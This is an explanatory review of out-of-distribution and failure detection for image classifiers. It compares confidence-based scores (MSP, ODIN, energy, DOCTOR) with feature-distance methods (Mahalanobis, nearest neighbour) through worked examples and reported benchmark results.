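# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers and knowing when a model is incompetent

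## What counts as an unfamiliar input and what counts as incompetence

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it then assigns a class to every picture it receives, whatever the picture shows. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag pictures that differ in kind from those examples, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which a well-built system rejects instead of labelling as food.

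Many deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so a confident error goes through without human review, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Whether an image resembles the training data and whether the classifier labels it correctly are separate questions. Treating OOD detection as the natural remedy for these errors assumes that a classifier is reliable on images like those in its training data and unreliable on others.

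### From pixels to probabilities

Inside the classifier a picture is a grid of numbers. Layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which form the network's last layer before classification. For each class the network then computes a weighted sum of the features. These raw class scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

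pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the answer, and that largest value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the standard confidence score.

Suppose a classifier for apes, bears and cats produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logits −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a low logit means weak evidence for a class, then a picture with weak evidence for all three classes can get the same probabilities as an ordinary picture of an ape. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, which leaves none for "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, blame this restriction for answers such as "baseball" for a picture of rocks. Developers can add an "other" class, but they then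 need training examples for it and can't collect examples of everything it should cover.

A classifier rarely spreads its probability evenly across the classes when given a strange picture, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. Tripling the logits above to 6, 3 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

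Novelty detection is older than deep networks and already mattered in Cold War radar, where an odd echo could mean a new type of aircraft. Bendale and Boult worked on the related problem of open set recognition for deep networks in 2015. A year later, Hendrycks and Gimpel set out standard tests with the MSP as the baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a large improvement on that baseline within a year, and hundreds of papers have followed.

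### Kinds of shift

An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the same distribution as the training data, which experiments usually represent with the held-out test set. An OOD image comes from a different distribution, but the term is vague unless one specifies how the distributions differ. Under covariate shift, the image looks different but shows a known class, so the classifier's answer may well be right. Under semantic shift, the image shows a class for which the classifier has no label, so every possible answer is wrong.

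Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the range of inputs with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears. A clear photograph of a bear from the same source as the training pictures is in-distribution (ID), and the same bear in fog is covariate shift. A meerkat is semantic shift, but only near OOD, because the picture still shows an animal in a natural setting. A house number is far OOD. They class an ape of a breed absent from the training pictures as covariate shift, because "ape" is still the right answer.

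Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found that some studies left images with covariate shift out of their tests and others treated them as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as ID because a good classifier ought to recognise it. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues mostly agrees but allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may want the model to give no answer on anything that departs from the training data.

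There is also no natural point at which a familiar picture becomes an unfamiliar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and accuracy fell at each step, from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%.

The terms "near" and "far" are just as loose. For a classifier of ten everyday objects and animals, Zhang and colleagues sort test collections by content, counting other object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. They dropped 1,203 images from one near collection because its classes overlapped with the ten. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort this way, so there they group the collections by how difficult they are for detectors. "Near OOD is harder" is therefore partly true by construction on that benchmark. They put OpenImage-O in the far group, whereas *Revisiting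 Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists it as a typical near collection.

### Competence, scope and self-knowledge

Competence is how likely the classifier's answer on a given input is to be right. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define it for single inputs as a generalisation of confidence that works with any measure of error. In *PaRCE* (2024), a paper on estimating it, competence is simply the probability that the predicted class equals the true class, given the image. The softmax output estimates something narrower, namely that probability on the assumption that the image is ID. Dropping the assumption gives, for any one image:

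competence = P(right if ID) × P(ID) + P(right if OOD) × P(OOD)

If the classifier's top probability is 0.95 and the image has a 0.6 chance of being in-distribution (ID), the first term is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If the alternative is an unknown class, the second term is zero, so competence is 0.57. If the alternative is a known class in fog, which the classifier gets right 80% of the time, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and competence is 0.89. The competency score in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) uses only the two factors in the first term. This makes it a lower bound on competence, which is safe for unknown classes but may be far too low for fog.

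Guérin and colleagues use a set instead of a probability. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. Scope is therefore specific to one trained model, and retraining the same network from different starting weights will probably move some images into or out of its scope. Whether an image is OOD depends only on the task and the training data, so two classifiers trained for the same task on the same data have the same OOD images but can differ in scope.

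One detector can therefore be right to reject a picture that a detector with a different target should keep. Jaeger and colleagues contrast an "outlier label", which ignores the classifier, with a "failure label", which records whether its answer was wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) makes a similar distinction for images with covariate shift. A detector of new classes should keep all of these images, while a failure detector should keep only those that the classifier gets right. For the ape-and-bear classifier, the targets differ as follows.

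| Picture and answer | Reject as a new class? | Reject as any shift? | Reject as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bear, answer "bear" | no | no | no |
| Ordinary bear, answer "ape" | no | no | yes |
| Bear in fog, answer "bear" | no | yes | no |
| Bear in fog, answer "ape" | no | yes | yes |
| Meerkat or house number, any answer | yes | yes | yes |

Some of the confusion comes from how papers define their terms. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" as the images on which the model's prediction is reliable, so the last column counts as OOD detection under its definition. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "misclassification detection" for errors on ID images. Failure detection is the wider task of ranking all of a model's answers so that a system can reject the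 wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error.

A classifier has self-knowledge, in the limited sense that experiments can test, to the extent that some signal from the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This doesn't imply awareness, and the signal doesn't have to be an accurate estimate of the probability that an answer is right. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class classifier was overconfident on a set of 1,000 images, with a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%. Its wrong answers still tended to have lower MSPs than its right ones, and deciding which answers to reject depends on that ordering.

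### Scores, thresholds and measures

Every detector of this sort consists of a score and a threshold. The score g(x) is a number for each image, here taken to be higher for images that the system should accept. The system answers when g(x) is at least the threshold τ and abstains otherwise. This is called selective classification, and *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) uses the term "selective classifier" for the pair of classifier and score. Raising τ removes more errors but also rejects more correct answers.

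The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing τ. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. What AUROC measures depends on the two groups being compared: shift detection for ID and OOD images, or failure detection for right and wrong answers. The same score can do well on the first task and badly on the second. In *ShiftGuard*, the MSP reached an AUROC of 0.923 at telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.822 for a score based on distance in feature space.

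FPR95 is the share of images that should be rejected but are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the images that should be accepted. If 50 of 200 unfamiliar images get through at that threshold, FPR95 is 25%. Papers differ on which group is positive. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues treats ID images as positive, which matches this definition. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. Swapping the groups leaves AUROC unchanged if the score's sign is also reversed, but it can change FPR95 considerably.

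Selective classification is measured by coverage, the share of images that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Lowering τ from its highest value to its lowest traces a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

Suppose a system ranks four images by score, and only the lowest-ranked answer is wrong. As the system accepts one, two, three and then all four images, its selective risk (the error rate among accepted images) is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with an average of 0.06. If only the top-ranked answer is wrong, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of 0.52.

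Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. AUROC for failures covers only the ranking, so a training method can raise it by adding errors that are easy to spot, even though the classifier gets worse. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident failures. In the four-image case, moving the error from last place to third adds 0.08, while moving it from second to first adds 0.25. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all images, not just the accepted ones, so each step up the ranking adds the same 0.06. Which weighting is better depends on how much worse a very confident mistake is than a mildly confident one. The choice can change how methods rank, as it did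 on five of their six data sets.

### A thousand images

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images, and a perfect detector in front of it rejects every OOD image, whether the shift is covariate or semantic.

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong | Perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 760 | 40 | accepts |
| Known classes in fog | 100 | 80 | 20 | rejects |
| Unknown classes | 100 | 0 | 100 | rejects |
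| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | rejects 200 |

The detector rejects 120 of the 160 errors, along with 80 correct answers, and leaves 40 errors among the 800 answers it accepts. Selective risk falls from 16% at full coverage to 5% at 80% coverage. A perfect failure detector would reject only the 160 errors, reducing the risk to zero at 84% coverage.

The OOD detector is perfect by the usual metrics, with an AUROC of 1 for separating ID from OOD images and an FPR95 of 0. If the same accept-or-reject decision is used to separate right answers from wrong ones, counting ties as half, the AUROC drops to about 0.83. Better OOD detection cannot close that gap, because the detector already labels every image correctly as ID or OOD.

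The results also depend on which kinds of shift the detector rejects. If it rejects only unknown classes, it discards no correct answers but catches 100 errors instead of 120, leaving 60 errors among 900 accepted answers (6.7%). They depend on the classifier too. If a different classifier gets 95 of the foggy images right, the OOD labels stay the same, but the detector that rejects all shift now discards 95 correct answers and catches 105 errors. These figures are invented, but Guérin and colleagues, among others, have measured the size of these gaps for real classifiers.

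### Four views of what to detect

There are four competing views of what a detector should look for. The confidence view is that the strength of the classifier's answer is a sufficient signal. The unfamiliarity view is that a detector should directly measure how far an image lies from the training data. The failure view is that a detector should look for the model's errors, even on ordinary images. The reasons view is that an answer deserves trust only if its grounds (the image regions, parts or named concepts behind it) are sound, so a detector must examine them as well as the strength of the answer.

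## The view that the classifier's own confidence is enough

A classifier already computes its confidence when it chooses an answer. Using that confidence as a detector requires no extra training, second network or collection of unfamiliar images, so it works even on a classifier that someone else trained. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls when an image lies between two known classes, and it often falls when an image fits none of them. A developer who only wants to know which answers to accept doesn't need to tell these cases apart, so a single score that drops in both would be enough.

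### One score for two tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this by using the MSP for both tasks. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes. To test error detection, they measured how well the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones on each test set. To test detection of unfamiliar images, they compared the whole test set with images from elsewhere. They gave the CIFAR classifiers random noise and photographs of scenes, and the digit classifier noise, letters and greyscale photographs of objects.

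| Training data | Test error | AUROC, right against wrong | AUROC, ID against OOD | Mean MSP, wrong answers | Mean MSP, OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The digit classifier gave even its wrong answers an average probability of 0.86, but ranking answers by probability still helps separate right from wrong because right answers tend to get higher probabilities.

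The AUROC figures may overstate how useful confidence scores are in practice. Only one in twenty CIFAR-10 answers was wrong, so even a good ranking flags many correct answers. The area under the precision-recall curve for CIFAR-10, roughly the share of real errors among flagged answers averaged over thresholds, was 0.43. Most of the OOD images were also far OOD. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's similar tests on text, a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles had an AUROC of only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is close to newswire.

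### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the image

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which keeps the MSP but computes it differently. The first step divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary MSP. With T = 1000 all the probabilities are nearly equal, but small differences between images remain, and a detector needs only those. For large T, the score rises and falls approximately with U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps.

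ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps separate them from OOD images. But at the same U₁, they also tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores. For a photograph of a dog, for example, the logit for "cat" is close to the top and the logit for "truck" is far below it, whereas an unfamiliar image may have one high logit and the rest bunched together. A high temperature shrinks the U₂ term, so U₁ determines the ranking. The benefit levels off once T passes about 100. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) skips the softmax and uses the average gap itself as a score, called LogitGap.

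ODIN's second step changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

This moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. The log of the score goes up by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, and that sum tends to be larger for ID images. So if an ID image and an OOD image start with the same score, the ID image usually ends up with the higher one.

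The best-known result comes from a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the plain MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. However, the researchers used OOD images to choose T and ε, tuning them for each OOD collection on 1,000 images held out from that collection. They report that the choice of tuning collection hardly matters.

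The gain almost disappears when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. The researchers trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%, so about four out of five images from the unknown classes were still accepted as known.

### What softmax discards

Consider three images and a classifier with three classes. Log-sum-exp in the last column is log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

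| Image | Logits | MSP | Average gap | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 8.5 | 10 | 10.0 |
| B | 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | 8.5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 10, 10, 1 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 10 | 10.7 |

Every logit for B is six lower than the matching logit for A. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same for both, so A and B get identical probabilities, even at a higher temperature. Only the last two columns reflect B's lower logits.

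The maximum logit is the simpler of these two scores. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. An ordinary photograph of a dog may fit two breeds equally well, as C does. Its maximum logit stays at 10, but its MSP drops to 0.50, so a detector that uses MSP to find unknown classes rejects it even though nothing about the dog is unfamiliar.

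Their experiments fit this account only in part. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the maximum logit improved average AUROC for OOD images by just 0.001. For a classifier of 365 scene types, it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that increase came from computer-generated blobs (0.72 to 0.98) and textures (0.65 to 0.79). For photographs of scene types missing from the training data, AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

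Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Low energy marks an image as familiar, so the detector uses −E(x), the log-sum-exp column. Its relation to the MSP is exact:

log MSP = maximum logit − log-sum-exp

For A this is 10 − 10.0005, and for B it is 4 − 4.0005. Both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference that a detector could use. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99, but the images' negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

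Across six OOD collections, the energy score lowered that classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the texture and house-number collections. The benefit was therefore mostly near the 95% threshold. Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to widen the energy gap. This lowered average FPR95 to 3.3% but required a large auxiliary set of OOD images.

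Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, attribute the advantage of raw logits to feature size. Images of unknown classes tend to produce smaller feature values, and softmax removes much of the information about size. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores sensitive to feature size remained effective on large data sets. Outlier Exposure, which trains on auxiliary OOD images, performed best on standard benchmarks but poorly at that scale.

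Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that energy tracks how probable an image is under the training distribution. They argue that training lowers the energy of training images. However, the usual training loss is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the logit of the true class, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which may depend on the network and how its developers trained it.

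Recent results vary widely between networks. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on ImageNet classifiers using five far-OOD collections. For ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, the average AUROC was 0.87 for energy and 0.74 for the MSP. For Swin-B, a transformer, it was 0.62 for energy and 0.82 for the MSP. Energy keeps information that softmax discards, but this does not always make it a better detector.

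### Scores for errors on known classes

When the aim is to catch errors, MSP is the better score for image C. If its probabilities are accurate, the classifier is wrong on half of images like C. C's MSP of 0.50 reflects this, but its maximum logit is the same as A's and its log-sum-exp is higher. The gap between the leading classes matters most for such errors, and the scores designed to detect unknown classes partly ignore it.

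Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, start from the rule that an ideal detector would follow. It would reject an answer when the odds of error, Pe/(1 − Pe), exceed a threshold, where Pe is the true probability that the answer is wrong. Since no one knows Pe, DOCTOR replaces it with a quantity computed from all the softmax probabilities:

g(x) = Σₖ pₖ², and the system rejects when (1 − g)/g > γ

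Here 1 − g is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the classifier's probabilities differ. Suppose the classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The MSP is 0.6 for both, but DOCTOR's ratio is 0.92 for the first and 1.27 for the second, so it treats the second prediction as less reliable.

Granese and colleagues prove that Pe lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, plus or minus a margin that grows as the classifier's probabilities depart from the true ones. When an image belongs to an unknown class, its true label is not among the classes the classifier can choose, so the bounds give no assurance.

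They then measured how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary test images. SVHN is a collection of house numbers.

| Data | Accuracy | MSP | DOCTOR | DOCTOR with input change | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.787 |
| TinyImageNet | 63% | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.782 |
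| SVHN | 96% | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.889 |

DOCTOR and the MSP are nearly tied until DOCTOR adds a small change to the image, similar to ODIN's. Even larger differences may mean little here. A second version of DOCTOR uses 1 − MSP instead of 1 − g, so it must rank images exactly as the MSP does. Yet its reported AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.842, compared with 0.869 for the MSP, probably because of how the calculation samples thresholds.

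The input change has a clearer effect. On CIFAR-10, it reduces the share of correct answers rejected from 17.9% to 13.9% for a system that catches 95% of errors. But it requires the network's gradients, which a user who sees only the output probabilities doesn't have.

Energy does worse than the MSP on all four data sets. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that ODIN, energy and the maximum logit also generally separate errors from correct predictions less well than the MSP, including on ImageNet. A developer who replaces the MSP with energy to reject more unknown classes may therefore let through more mistakes on known ones. Jaeger and colleagues have compared confidence scores more widely, on shifted images as well as ordinary ones.

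Granese and colleagues also tested a mixture in which half of the images to reject were OOD and half were in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong. With scenes as the OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, DOCTOR reached an AUROC of 0.956, ODIN 0.954 and energy 0.936. These results support the idea that one score can detect both OOD images and errors, at least when the OOD images differ from the training data as much as scenes differ from CIFAR-10.

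### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An MSP of 0.5 can mean that the image is ambiguous or that the network learned too little about images of its kind. A single network's probabilities don't separate these. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), with a recipe in three parts:

1. Train with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual classification loss qualifies.
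2. Add adversarial training, which includes slightly altered images chosen to raise the loss, so that predictions change smoothly around each training image.
3. Train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities.

Suppose two networks each give an image probabilities of 0.5 for "ape" and 0.5 for "bear". Both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. For a second image, one network gives "ape" a probability of 1 and the other gives "bear" a probability of 1. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class on both images, but for the second image all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

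*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two parts in these terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the labels themselves, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the right model, grows with the spread between networks. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, gives one way to put numbers on the split:

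entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left side is 1 bit for both images. For the first image, all of it is label ambiguity, and for the second, all of it is disagreement. More training data could reduce only the disagreement.

If the averaged probabilities are accurate, either answer is wrong half the time, so a system that only accepts or rejects can use the average and ignore whether the networks disagree. Disagreement matters when the system must choose what to do next, such as asking for a clearer photograph or adding a class to the training data. It is also informative only if the networks disagree on unfamiliar images, and networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake. An ensemble of five needs five rounds of training and five passes for every image, so the argument that confidence requires no extra computation no longer applies.

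### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of answers with an MSP of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar MSPs and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Rejecting errors, however, depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

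Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images. If it gives every answer an MSP of 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5 because the 20 wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones. If it instead gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98, it is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1. An adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can correct the probabilities without changing which answers a system rejects first.

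Some calibration methods make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) examined training methods that counter overconfidence, including mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. These methods lower confidence on all images, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy. But many right answers become underconfident, and their confidence scores overlap more with those of wrong answers, so errors are harder to find.

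*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes that calibration generally harms error detection and argues that suitable techniques can help in certain tasks. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also reports improving calibration and error detection together. A low calibration error is no evidence that a system will choose correctly which answers to reject and which to keep, so a developer has to measure separately how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

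### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

The case for relying on a classifier's own confidence is much stronger if making classifiers more accurate also makes them better at rejecting unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on some classes of a data set and treating the remaining classes as unknown. Across five standard tests and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for separating known from unknown classes was 0.95.

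Part of that correlation may come from the data, since an easy data set such as MNIST raises both figures. Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every network receives the same images. They took two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from the larger ImageNet database, a "hard" set close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and an "easy" set far from them. The correlation across types of network was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Within the ResNet family of convolutional networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

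They also improved a baseline classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, this raised the AUROC of the MSP from 0.577 to 0.827. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 0.830. A much more elaborate open-set method with comparable training improvements reached 0.825. Some of the progress that papers credited to new detection methods may therefore have come from better-trained classifiers.

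Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why classifiers with lower test error tend to be better at detecting unknown classes. Training with a proper scoring rule would produce a calibrated classifier if data were unlimited, so they argue that a classifier with lower test error should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. However, calibration concerns only images of known classes and doesn't limit confidence on other images. Other researchers have shown that confidence can stay high far from the training data. The correlation is therefore an experimental result that still needs an explanation.

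An accurate classifier can also be unreliable at detecting unknown classes. Their ResNet-50 classified 78.8% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, but its maximum logit separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.787 on the easy set and 0.728 on the hard one.

Later studies found a weaker link between accuracy and detection among the most accurate networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) graded unknown classes by how difficult they are to detect. At most levels of difficulty, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.6 to 0.73, but among the most accurate fifth of networks it was only 0.34 to 0.43. The best predictor of detection in that group was how well a network's confidence ranked its errors on known classes, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. This favours the view that confidence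 is enough, since networks whose confidence ranks their errors well also tend to detect unknown classes well.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways, so that network design did not vary. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD collections. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training methods raised accuracy above the baseline. No detector was best for every training method. A developer who relies on confidence therefore still has to find out which score suits a particular network, and for unknown classes that requires the kind of OOD test images that using confidence was meant to make unnecessary.

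## The view that unfamiliarity should be measured directly

Because softmax only compares the known classes, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a cat. Supporters of the unfamiliarity view therefore measure how much the image differs from the training data instead of relying on the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a network has two features. The logit for "cat" is the first feature, and the logit for "dog" is its negative. A cat with features (3, 0) gets logits of 3 and −3, and an MSP of 0.998. An aeroplane with features (3, 20) gets the same logits, because neither logit uses the second feature. No score computed only from the logits can separate the two images, even though they are 20 units apart in feature space.

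Real networks have many such unused directions. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the answer or its confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that altered images until they no longer resembled anything in the training data, while confidence stayed high.

### Distance to the class means

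Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance from the centre of each known class. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features spread around their own class mean. The score for an image with features f(x) is

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

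This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Unlike Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as small if the training features often vary that much in that direction.

For example, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a standard deviation of 3 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (6, 0) is 6 units from the mean, but that is two standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0, 2) is 2 units away but has a Mahalanobis distance of 4. A Euclidean detector would reject (6, 0) first, while a Mahalanobis detector would reject (0, 2) first.

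The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that such features would lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier doesn't imply such features. They also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as softmax. That shows the classes are well separated, but not that their features are normally distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested features of this kind for normality and rejected it for every class.

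The best-known early results came from combining distance with other techniques. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% with the MSP, 13.5% with ODIN and 45.5% with the plain Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues then changed each image slightly to raise M(x), much as ODIN does for its own score, and FPR95 fell to 7.7%. It fell to 3.6% when they also combined distances from several layers of the network.

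The second addition did not improve detection on larger problems. When Wang and colleagues included earlier layers for BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC for separating ID from OOD images was 0.56, compared with 0.87 using the last layer alone.

### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption about the shape of each class. They store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

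z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, score = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. The experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, with the threshold set using only in-distribution images.

Dividing by ‖f(x)‖ rescales every feature vector to length one, so only its direction counts. Without rescaling, the method works badly because ID images tend to have longer feature vectors and can lie far apart. Suppose a stored training image has features (10, 1), a new image of the same class has (20, 2), and an unfamiliar image has (2, 4). The new image of the same class is 10.0 units from the stored one, while the unfamiliar image is only 8.5 units away. After rescaling, the distances are 0 and 0.97. On ImageNet, rescaling lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. It also discards the length of the feature vector, which Vaze and colleagues credit for the success of raw logits.

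Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, thresholding this distance is equivalent to thresholding an estimate of training-data density in that part of feature space. They assume that OOD images are spread evenly over the regions where training data are sparse, so the result doesn't cover unknown classes whose features fall among those of known classes. This gap underlies the broader objection that feature distance measures the wrong thing.

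Their FPR95 results on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 depend heavily on the OOD collection.

| Score | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% |

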